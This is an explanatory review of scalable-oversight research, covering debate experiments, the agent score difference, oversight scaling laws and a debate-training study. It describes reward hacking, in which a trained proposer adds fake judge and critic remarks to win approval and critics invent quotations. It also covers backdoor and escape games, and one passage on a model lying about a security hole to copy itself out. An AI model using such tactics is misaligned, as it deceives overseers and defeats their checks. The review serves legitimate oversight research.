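A judge who answers correctly after a debate may have already known the answer. Researchers usually control for this by testing judges without help, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested the same judges before and after the debate. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments. One was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only funded exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges had no hidden text to rely on. The researchers aimed for a balance between judges whose general view of the topic was right and judges whose view was wrong.

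People's accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92) before the basic debate to 57.6% (53 of 92) after it (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple comparisons). With consultancy, it went from 51.3% (41 of 80) to 48.8% (39 of 80) (p = 1.0). The study's 507 human judgments cover five experiments, including ones in which people deliberated in groups.

The two groups started 10 points apart, which accounts for more than half of the difference between their changes in accuracy. Their final scores differ by 9 points, but with groups this small the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 15 points. A final accuracy of 57.6% is also not clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. The experiment does support the claim that people who changed their minds after a debate moved towards the truth more often than away from it, though some of this may be a recovery from a starting accuracy that was low by chance.

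Model judges, tested without any instructions about what to believe, started from a very different position:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
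| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Of the models, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, while Gemma, a small open model, fell to about chance. Debate raised people's accuracy the most, but they still finished less accurate than every model in the table except Gemma. A judge who starts at 93% accuracy can gain at most 7 points, so measuring the change in accuracy favours judges who start low.

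Carro and colleagues also gave model judges a general belief about each topic, true in half the cases and false in the other half, which lowered the larger models' starting accuracy to between 50% and 54%. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% (p = 0.022) and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1% (p < 0.001). It made no significant difference to the accuracy of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A judge that kept a false belief may have been unconvinced by the debate, or it may have been following the instruction to answer from that perspective.

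### Why the gains cannot be averaged

A reader who wants a single estimate of how much debate helps might collect the published gains and take the mean. The main candidates, in percentage points, are not the same kind of number:

| Study and judges | Gain | Compared with | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, model judge | 28 | No help | Accuracy |
| Khan and colleagues, model judge | 22 | Consultancy | Accuracy |
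| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 10 | Consultancy | Accuracy |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 10 | Consultancy | Accuracy |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | −2 | Consultancy | Accuracy |
| Parrish and colleagues, after rebuttals | −2.6 | Story and quotes | Accuracy, with abstentions as failures |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | −0.2 to 15.7 | Open consultancy | Macro-F1 |
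| Carro and colleagues, human judges | 16.3 | The same people beforehand | Accuracy |

The macro-F1 gains have to be left out, because macro-F1 can change by 24 points while accuracy stays the same. Converting them to accuracy would require knowing how many right and wrong solutions each judge approved. The accuracy gains over no help, over quotes and over people's own first answers also measure different things. For example, a judge who has already read the quotes has less to learn from a debate than one who has read nothing.

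The remaining four accuracy gains are over consultancy and average 10 points. All come from QuALITY questions with the story hidden from the judge. But in three of them the consultant was a model, and its skill at lying affects the gain as much as the quality of the debate does. The mean also depends on which judges the researchers included. Adding another model judge or another batch of GPT-4 debates would change it, even if debate worked just as well as before.

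Converting the gains to PGR, as Khan and colleagues also do with theirs, would put them on a scale with the same endpoints, but the tasks and floors would still differ. The variation in the gains is more informative than any average because it shows that debate tends to help when the debaters know something the judge does not and the judge can check what they point to.

### From judging to training

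Debate is meant to be a training method, but most of these experiments involved no training. The researchers prompted existing models to debate and measured how often the judge was right. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a proxy and note that the theoretical guarantees apply only to debaters that have finished training against the judge.

Existing models are imperfect substitutes for trained debaters. Their developers had already trained them to be honest, among other things, and Khan and colleagues found that debaters and consultants defending the wrong answer often conceded, which makes the judge's task easy. Training on the judge's verdicts would penalise conceding and reward whatever lies the judge believed, so experiments without this training could overstate judge accuracy. They could also understate it, because training would improve honest debaters too. When human judges chose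 the wrong answer after a debate, the most common cause was a weak argument from the debater defending the right one.

Training also changes which of the judge's mistakes matter. Suppose a judge is right in 90% of debates between untrained debaters, and wrong in the 10% where the wrong side cites a long but irrelevant passage. A debater trained against this judge will learn to cite such passages every time, and the 90% figure will no longer describe the judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues' model judges, for example, favoured longer arguments, even worse ones, and sometimes accepted unverified quotes despite their instructions. The researchers controlled the preference for length with strict word limits, but a judge may have biases that nobody has noticed.

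Selecting the most persuasive of several drafts gives a rough idea of what training might do, since both favour whatever the judge likes. The evidence from such selection is mixed. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues found that choosing the best of four drafts made debaters more persuasive but did not significantly improve accuracy, which they regard as a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method. Selecting from even 16 drafts optimises for the judge's approval far less than thousands of steps of reinforcement learning would.

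The two kinds of error also affect training differently, though accuracy counts them equally. Elasky and colleagues point out that approving a wrong solution teaches a model to produce bad work, while rejecting a right one mostly withholds a reward. A method that approves fewer wrong solutions but rejects more right ones could therefore be better for training, even if its accuracy is the same or slightly lower.

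Features of debate that do not improve a judge's verdicts may still matter in training. In the three successful pairs of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. A single critique was therefore about as good as a debate for labelling existing solutions, and it required less computation. But training against an opponent that can reply could teach a debater to avoid claims that the opponent can refute, and only an experiment that trains debaters can show whether this happens. Some researchers go further and argue that judge accuracy is the wrong target for evaluating debate.

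## Measures meant to compare any oversight method

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. They use the example of a judge that believes everything a model tells it. If the model tells the truth 90% of the time, this judge will be right 90% of the time without having supervised anything, and will not notice if the model starts to lie more often. They also object that existing debate experiments do not generalise to other oversight methods.

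They propose the agent score difference (ASD), which measures how much better an AI scores with the judge when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one. Training on a judge's verdicts pushes a model towards whatever scores best, so a positive ASD means training would reward honesty. The trusting judge rewards truth and lies equally, so its ASD is zero.

### One question, two runs

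To compute ASD, researchers run the same question twice, and the agent argues for a different answer each time:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the agent argues for it, and p(false) is the corresponding probability for the false answer. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, ASD is −0.22 + 0.51 = 0.29, using natural logarithms. The two probabilities can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate conversations. This agent does better by telling the truth, but its lies are still fairly convincing.

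Most existing experiments limit the problem of the trusting judge by making the consultant defend each answer equally often, which holds such a judge to 50%. In the example above, the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 in one run and 0.4 in the other, an average of 0.6. That average is above 0.5 exactly when p(true) is greater than p(false), which is also when ASD is positive. The criticism applies fully only where the agent chooses which answer to defend, as in open consultancy.

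In a debate where both sides write at the same time and the same model plays both, ASD adds no information to the judge's score. Both answers have a defender in either run, so swapping the roles changes nothing important, and the judge's probability for the false answer is 1 minus its probability for the true one. If the true answer gets 0.8, ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.2, or 1.39. In a debate where the sides take turns, speaking first or last may be an advantage, so the two runs can differ. In consultancy, the two runs are separate conversations, and p(true) doesn't determine p(false).

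ASD can also score methods that involve no argument. In Sudhir and colleagues' published software, an oversight method is any procedure that takes an agent, a question and an answer to argue for, and returns a probability from the judge. Supervised learning fits if the supervisor labels the question without hearing from the agent, and the agent's score is the probability the supervisor gives to its answer. RLHF fits if a person rates the agent's answer and explanation without hearing an opponent.

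### A test on school mathematics

Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school word problems, in a small experiment that Anthropic funded. A Claude model wrote a plausible wrong answer to each problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was the only judge. The five agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The calculator was meant to give some agents an advantage that the judge lacked.

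| Method | What the judge hears | ASD | Expected judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | Both sides | 1.37 to 1.42 | −0.16 to −0.14 |
| Naive judge | Nothing | 1.24 | −0.24 |
| "Propaganda" | One side, with no questions | 1.23 | −0.34 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | One side, with questions | 0.28 to 0.37 | −0.63 to −0.55 |

These figures use the Brier score instead of the logarithm, which penalises a judge by the squared distance between its probability, p, and certainty. Some of the values are above 1, which implies the two-outcome version, −2(1 − p)². In that version ASD cannot exceed 2, and the example of 0.8 and 0.6 gives 0.24. An ASD from this experiment therefore can't be compared with one computed from logarithms.

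The naive judge has an ASD of 1.24 without hearing any arguments, because it can solve most of the problems itself. Under the two-outcome Brier score, that corresponds to an average probability of about 81% for the true answer. The two simultaneous versions of debate correspond to about 85% and 86%. Debate therefore added only 4 or 5 percentage points, so ASD needs to be compared with a baseline without arguments, just as judge accuracy does.

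Consultancy did far worse than no help. It also did far worse than propaganda, although the main difference was that the judge could ask questions in consultancy. The agents' instructions also differed, which may explain some of the gap.

The expected judge score (higher is better) ranks the four kinds of method in the same order as ASD, so the experiment contains no case where ASD overturns a ranking based on the judge. The two measures differ most on propaganda, which nearly ties with the naive judge on ASD but has a clearly worse expected judge score.

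Sudhir and colleagues also examined whether agents that are more successful with the judge benefit more from telling the truth. More successful agents did benefit more in all four versions of debate. In consultancy, the slope of this trend was negative in two versions and positive in the other two, ranging from −7.2 to 6.8. But propaganda had the steepest positive slope, at 12.1, so the trend is not specific to debate. Five agents are also too few to estimate it well.

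### Simulated lies and average incentives

The agents in this experiment lied because they were instructed to argue for an assigned answer. As in the debate experiments, honesty training may make their lies less convincing, which lowers p(false) and raises ASD. A model that had learned to lie for its own ends might be much more convincing. Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Consultancy experiments share it, but it matters more for ASD because the whole measure depends on how convincing the agent's lies are.

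They also point out that ASD is an average. If it is 1 on nine questions and −3 on a tenth, the average is 0.6, which looks good, but a model trained on these verdicts would learn to lie on the tenth question. If that question is whether a piece of code contains a security hole, one successful lie could be enough for an AI to copy itself out of the developer's control. They suggest also reporting the worst ASD, and repeating the work on harder problems and with reasoning models. The number of turns made no difference in their debates, and they want that finding tested on mathematics difficult enough for a longer debate to be useful.

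*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that debaters who honestly follow the rules can still disclose information they should withhold through the transcript. An ASD computed from the judge's verdicts would not reflect such disclosures.

Another way to find out what a judge rewards is to see which answers an agent gives when it does everything it can to win. The forum post *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* does this with a version of the 2018 image experiment by Irving and colleagues. The agent sees a whole image and names what it shows, while the judge sees only four of the image's 36 squares. A search procedure picks the agent's answer and squares to score as well as possible with the judge. The post's main measure is selection accuracy, the share of images for which the agent's answer is correct, and its second is judge accuracy.

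The two can differ widely. These results are for handwritten digits, with judges that trained on the debates and saw the squares but not the agents' answers:

| Rule for the opponent | Judge accuracy | Selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only criticises the agent's answer | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Must also name an answer, before any squares are shown | 58.4% | 93.8% |

The second rule scores very poorly on judge accuracy, yet the agent's answers were slightly better under it. When the agent's answer is strong, the opponent's best move is to name the same digit. Neither side then gains by showing one square rather than another, so the judge sees uninformative evidence. This result supports the case against judge accuracy better than the mathematics experiment does, although it comes from a toy problem and agents with no lasting tendencies of their own.

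In the post, the best policy learned by judges who could see the agent's answer was mostly to believe it, which complicates the example of the trusting judge. A judge that believed every claim would let the agent say anything, but one that catches some lies can deter lying and then safely believe most other claims.

### Oversight as a game with ratings

ASD describes an oversight method with a particular judge and particular agents, but it doesn't predict what happens when the agents become much more capable. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) addresses that question by treating oversight as a game between an overseer, the "Guard", and a system that tries to defeat it, the "Houdini". Each model plays both roles against the other models and receives an Elo score for each role. The usual Elo formula then converts the gap between the overseer's and the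 opponent's scores into the overseer's chance of winning.

To extend this to future systems, the researchers relate skill at the game to general ability, g, for which they use a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots' replies. They expect skill to follow three straight lines:

- E(g) = E₁ when g is below g₁
- E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
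- E(g) = E₂ when g is above g₂

Below g₁, a model is too weak to play at all. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill. Above g₂, further ability makes no difference, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses. All three phases appeared in a simple counting game, where the models wrote programs that played each other. For the oversight games, the researchers used only as many of the three lines as the data justified.

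There were four of these games. The success rates in the last column are for a system 400 Arena points above the overseer.

| Game | What the overseer must do | As models become more capable | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one killer among them | Both roles improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the true answer | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
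| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a hidden flaw in a program | Both roles improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI escaping from a fictional company | Monitors improve, escaping AIs hardly at all | 9.4% |

A steep line can reflect skills other than deception. In Backdoor Code, an attacker had to write code that contained a flaw but still passed the program's ordinary tests. More capable models managed this more often, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the reviewer. The attackers' line therefore reflects how well they program more than how well they deceive.

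### What the success rates assume

The percentages are estimates for nested oversight of a system 400 points above the first overseer, not observations of a weak model overseeing that system directly. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so the overall success rate is the product of the rates for each step. Engels and colleagues calculate this rate for different numbers of steps and report the best result.

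In a hypothetical game, both roles gain one point of skill per point of general ability, and the overseer is 400 points better when the two models are equally capable. Against a target 400 points more capable, oversight in a single step succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. Three steps give 56%, so two is best. Without the overseer's advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps 6%. The results for Backdoor Code and Wargames are close to 9%.

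The calculation assumes that the lines stay straight beyond the models tested. The 14 models spanned 274 Arena points, from 1,103 to 1,377, so every estimate for a 400-point gap depends partly on extrapolation. The models date from early 2025 or before, and far more capable ones have since appeared. Engels and colleagues also assume that neither role reaches its upper limit and that the steps are independent. If one overseer's blind spot passes to the next, errors could build up along the chain. As in the ASD experiment, the systems misbehaved because the researchers had told them to.

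The 51.7% for debate is only slightly better than chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random players almost never win the other three games. Measured from 50%, the estimate for debate covers only 3.4% of the distance to perfect oversight, which would rank it last instead of first. Random guessing also explains why the curve for debate levels off near 50% as the gap grows. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the team's forum summary of the paper, gives a success rate close to zero in their games for gaps above about 1,000 points, but the paper's figure of roughly 50% is the better one for debate.

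### Which programmes the measures cover

Both measures apply most naturally to debate, the only one of the four programmes on which researchers have tried them directly. ASD could also be applied to sandwiching, since a person questioning an assistant has much the same role as a judge in consultancy. Researchers would have to make the assistant argue for the wrong answer as well as the right one, which Bowman and colleagues did not do. Elo scores for sandwiching would require many assistants and many groups of people.

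ASD is harder to apply to weak-to-strong training. It could treat the weak supervisor as a judge who labels each question without hearing any arguments, but it would then score the labels, while PGR measures how far the student surpasses them. Two students trained on the same labels could have PGRs of 0.2 and 0.8, and their training method would have the same ASD in both cases. Engels and colleagues say their framework could include training on weak labels as a game, but leave this to future work. This would first require defining a win, because the student in these experiments isn't trying to defeat its supervisor.

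Both measures could score the model that gives AI feedback, as long as the questions have correct answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* includes a baseline much like ordinary AI feedback, in which the judge sees only the problem and a proposed solution. Researchers can check the judge's labels against the same answer key in this baseline, in consultancy and in debate.

A harmlessness preference score has no such answer key. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that ASD could extend beyond true and false answers if each possible answer had a value, such as a quality rating, but somebody would have to supply those values. If crowdworkers did, ASD would measure how well a method rewards what crowdworkers like, and a harmful reply that fooled them would count as a good one. Engels and colleagues would like to try more realistic settings, including RLHF, but an oversight Elo needs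 a rule for when the overseer has won, and people may disagree about whether it has won in a conversation about a sensitive subject.

### Use since 2025

Neither measure appears to be widely used. Engels and colleagues cite the ASD paper as a framework for comparing methods but do not compute ASD for their own games. Recchia and colleagues cite the work on scaling laws but report accuracy. Carro and colleagues also report accuracy, and cite that work only when defining scalable oversight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes the work on scaling laws as a "meta perspective" and calls its own contribution complementary.

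*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* repeats the finding that debate had the highest success rate of the four games, without mentioning that a random judge would do almost as well. It reports its own results in macro-F1 instead of ASD. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, cites neither paper. It reports accuracy, PGR and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct answers.

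The amount of work these measures require may partly explain this. ASD requires two runs per question, with an agent willing to argue for either answer. An oversight Elo requires a population of models. In Wargames, 13 models played each other in both roles, 50 times per pairing, for a total of 8,450 games. A laboratory that wants to know whether a new method improves one model can find out with less work by using an answer key, and it has little reason to do more for a scale on which nobody else has published a score.

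## Debate and AI feedback compared in one training experiment

Researchers can compare two approaches without a new unit of measurement if they train the same model both ways and check both results against the same answer key. Google DeepMind did this for debate and AI feedback in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. Zachary Kenton, first author of the 2024 debate experiments, also led this work. The 2024 study prompted existing models to debate, whereas this one trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts.

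### One model, three sources of reward

Every run started from the same model, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model solved mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Half of the problems were for training and half were for validation, which tests the model on problems it has not trained on. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge and did not change during training.

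The runs differed in where the reward came from:

- **AI feedback alone:** The model wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. The judge voted eight times, and the reward was the share of votes in favour, so six votes earned 0.75.
- **Debate:** The same model also played a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short critique before the judge voted. If the proposer of the solution earned 0.75, the critic earned 0.25.
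- **True answers:** A program compared the final answer with the answer key and gave a reward of 1 or 0. This run served as the ceiling.

In the first two cases, the researchers used the answer key only to measure the results. The proposer and the critic could reason privately, and the judge saw only what they presented.

The researchers had the judge solve the problems itself to check that it was the weaker model. It got 66.7% of the validation problems right. The model in training started slightly below that accuracy but soon exceeded it.

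A developer who trained a model this way would keep only the proposer's first answer. The team's blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compares the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney. The critic may lie, as long as the pressure it creates leads to correct and well-behaved solutions.

### Tracking the judge with the Matthews coefficient

The researchers wanted to know whether the judge could still tell right solutions from wrong ones as training went on. They measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

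MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right solutions the judge approves, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it approves and FN the right ones it rejects. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is correct, 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 means every verdict is wrong.

Both judges in the macro-F1 example were 80% accurate. One approved 70 of the 80 right solutions and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Its MCC is (70 × 10 − 10 × 10) / √(80 × 80 × 20 × 20) = 600/1,600, or about 0.38. The other approved all 100 solutions, which makes the formula zero divided by zero, so its MCC is counted as 0 by convention.

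A judge that approved everything would become more accurate during training simply because the proposer improved. MCC is less sensitive to the share of correct solutions, and it also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject correct ones.

The researchers define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training. This definition is slightly too broad, because MCC may also fall without hacking if the proposer improves and makes only subtle mistakes, which are harder to catch. The evidence for hacking is stronger when the reward rises while the proposer's accuracy falls.

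### Rising rewards and falling accuracy

With AI feedback alone, the reward kept rising throughout training, but accuracy on the validation problems rose and then declined, while the judge's MCC fell steadily. The proposer had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or an imaginary critic. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

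One problem was to count the possible orders in which a secretary could type the letters remaining after lunch. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the top of a pile in order during the day, the secretary always types the top letter, and letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime. The trained model answered 128 because its solution always put letter 9 next, which left only one order for each possible pile. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may receive it later in the afternoon. A pile of k older letters therefore allows k + 2 orders, and the correct total is 704. After its solution, the model added remarks from an imaginary critic who found no flaws and an imaginary judge who found the logic clean, and the real judge approved the answer.

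With debate, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. The proposer still took shortcuts late in training, but it did not develop the same hacking behaviour, and the judge kept working through solutions step by step. In one debate, the proposer calculated the minimum of an expression using a boundary value that no permitted numbers can reach. The critic explained the error in fewer than 100 words, and the judge rejected the solution. In another, the critic invented an objection to a correct solution, which the judge checked and dismissed.

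These were the highest accuracies on the validation problems:

| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate's peak was 2.1 points higher than AI feedback's. The researchers put the probability that debate was really better at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats the model's several attempts at each problem as independent, although a problem that is hard on one attempt is also hard on the others. They consider debate's stability more important in practice than its slightly higher peak.

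Part of that stability could come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the AI-feedback runs' learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. A proposer that changes more slowly will take longer to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The three AI-feedback runs differed only in their random seeds, so they do not show how soon accuracy would have fallen at the lower rate.

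Two findings suggest that slow training is not the whole explanation. Debate reached a higher peak, which a delay alone would not obviously produce. When the researchers had proposers and critics from different stages of training play each other, both seemed to have stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training. Accuracy held steady after that.

### Word limits and weaker judges

Debate beat AI feedback only after the researchers restricted the critic. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. According to the blog post, accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, prevented this, and all four debate runs in the table had such limits. The researchers think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless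 the rules prevent it.

A 150-word limit may be too short for a critic to explain a subtle error, and it may not work for other tasks or judges. The published result therefore applies to debate with this particular safeguard, which the researchers found by trial and error.

They also tried two ways to improve the AI-feedback baseline. In one, the judge picked the better of two solutions, and in the other, the proposer had to write short numbered steps. Both did worse than the baseline. Trying them makes the comparison fairer, though two failed attempts do not rule out a better form of AI feedback.

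Even with a word limit, the critic did not become honest. Its standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and it often did so early in training. By the end it rarely did, because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. It pointed out steps the proposer had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems. Prompting it instead to make the strongest case against every solution led to the same behaviour.

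The rewards also overrode instructions to the proposer. When the researchers told it to give wrong but convincing answers, it did so at first, then stopped and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. They call this a mild test, because a model that had learned bad behaviour in training might not give it up so easily.

To test a weaker judge, the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its response to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, AI feedback alone led to the fastest hacking. Debate did better, especially when the proposer could reply to the critique. Its accuracy with this rebuttal was close to that of debate without a rebuttal under the normal judge. Adding a rebuttal did not improve results with the normal judge.

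In the debates with the weakened judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. The proposer learned to respond with capital letters and accusations. Accuracy still improved, so a good score for the trained model does not guarantee that its training debates were informative.

The judge may also be part of the reason debate stopped short of the ceiling. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a critic on the correct answers. The critic learned to label solutions reasonably well when rewarded for correct labels, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic for the critic to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

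### What the 45% measures

The researchers report that debate recovered about 45% of the performance gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

This is a PGR whose floor is the performance reached with AI feedback, a competing method that had already improved the model. In the original PGR, Burns and colleagues used the weak supervisor's own performance as the floor. A score of 0 here would mean that debate was no better than AI feedback, even if both had raised the model's performance far above its judge's.

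The 45% is also imprecise. The published intervals imply a 95% range of roughly 20% to 80%, and the true range is wider because those intervals are too narrow. The ceiling comes from a single run, so its variation between runs is unknown.

The judge's own score of 66.7% gives a floor closer to the original definition. The paper does not report PGRs with this floor, but its accuracies are enough to calculate them:

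- Debate: (74.74 − 66.70) / (77.30 − 66.70) = 8.04 / 10.60 = 0.76
- AI feedback: (72.63 − 66.70) / (77.30 − 66.70) = 5.93 / 10.60 = 0.56

By this measure, AI feedback closed 56% of the gap between the judge and the ceiling, and debate closed another 20%. The published figure is the share of the remaining 44% that debate closed, which is about 45%.

The recalculated figures still do not follow the original definition exactly. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned their weak supervisors on correct answers, but Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite received no training on these problems. Such training would probably have raised its score, and a higher floor would lower both PGRs. If the judge had reached 70%, for example, the same runs would give these results:

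| Floor | AI feedback | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Peak with AI feedback (72.6%), as published | 0 | 0.45 |
| Judge's own score (66.7%), recalculated | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Judge after fine-tuning (70%), hypothetical | 0.36 | 0.65 |

The supervisor's role also differs. In weak-to-strong training, the student learns from the supervisor's own answers. Here the judge only assesses a stronger model's answers, and assessing an answer may be easier or harder than solving the problem. The judge's score as a problem solver is therefore only a rough indication of how good a supervisor it is.

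### Peaks chosen with the answer key

All these calculations use peak accuracy. For each run, the researchers found the point in training with the best accuracy on the validation problems, allowing for uncertainty, and used the results from around that point. Finding the peak requires the correct answers. Without them, a developer would see only the reward, which kept rising in the AI-feedback runs long after accuracy had begun to fall.

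The published comparison therefore assumes that developers using AI feedback would stop training at the best moment. Burns and colleagues ruled out stopping this way as cheating in their own experiments.

Debate would have a larger advantage in a comparison at the end of training. Suppose AI feedback had fallen to 69% by then, while debate and the ceiling had stayed at their peaks. With AI feedback as the floor, debate's PGR would be 5.74/8.30, or 0.69 instead of 0.45. With the judge as the floor, debate's PGR would stay at 0.76 and AI feedback's would drop from 0.56 to 0.22.

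An endpoint score depends on how long the researchers choose to train. A short run could end before the hacking begins, and a long one could make AI feedback look arbitrarily bad. The researchers also plotted accuracy throughout training, which avoids both problems but does not produce a single number that others can quote.

### Accuracy gains despite a misled judge

In another experiment in 2026, Wells and colleagues trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious critiques, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The debate was therefore a success when measured by the proposer's accuracy, even though the judge's verdicts were becoming less accurate.

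Both can happen at once because reinforcement learning depends on which attempts receive more reward. Suppose half of the solutions are right, and a judge approves 30% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The judge is correct only 60% of the time, but a right solution still receives three times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training pushes the proposer toward right solutions.

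The DeepMind researchers suggest that the task in that experiment was too easy. The model, Qwen3-30B, could already solve most of the problems and judge most of the solutions, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The two experiments also used different models, debate rules and training methods, so it is unclear which difference kept DeepMind's judge reliable. Carro and colleagues describe the DeepMind result as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with standard AI feedback, but they still consider exploitation of the judge an unsolved problem.

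One test, done without training the model, raises doubts about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 coding, formal proof and visual reasoning problems, along with 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the model submitted whichever of several solutions a weak judge scored highest. On the coding problems, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect, but choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference.

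In DeepMind's preliminary experiments, by contrast, debate with a critic that did not learn performed no better than AI feedback alone. The two results may be compatible, since a trained proposer might learn to defeat a critic that never changes, while selection among 20 solutions might not produce one that does. Arcadia's researchers acknowledge that their test may have been too weak or too easy to reveal the benefit of a better critic.

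### Debate scored by a student's accuracy

In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) combined debate with weak-to-strong training. Two copies of a strong model, Qwen-14B, debated whether an answer was correct. A weaker model, Qwen-7B, then learned to label answers by training on correctly labelled examples that included the debate transcripts. Finally, the strong model trained on the weak model's labels. In the full method, four weak models each saw a different debate about the same question, and the researchers averaged their labels.

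Because the final score is the student's accuracy, this experiment gives debate a PGR with the original kind of floor, the ordinary weak supervisor without debates. The table shows accuracy, with PGR in brackets:

| Method | SciQ (science) | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | CosmosQA (reading) | Anthropic preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor (floor) | 90.0% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 48.8% |
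| Ordinary weak-to-strong training | 91.5% (0.44) | 88.0% (0.51) | 88.2% (0.30) | 49.5% (0.35) |
| With debate, one weak model | 91.7% (0.50) | 88.2% (0.56) | 88.4% (0.39) | 49.5% (0.35) |
| With debate, four weak models | 92.6% (0.76) | 88.7% (0.69) | 88.8% (0.57) | 50.2% (0.70) |
| Strong model on correct labels (ceiling) | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 50.8% |

The full method had the highest PGR on every task, but it improved accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.1 points over ordinary training. Most of that gain came from combining four weak models. With a single weak model, debate added 0.2 points on three tasks and nothing on the fourth. Combining four models that had all seen the same debate helped little, so the variety of the debates seems to matter.

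Debate's PGR of 0.70 on Anthropic's preference data is misleadingly high, because neither model had learned the task. The student was right 50.2% of the time and the ceiling was 50.8%, both close to chance. The PGR therefore measures progress across a 2-point gap around chance.

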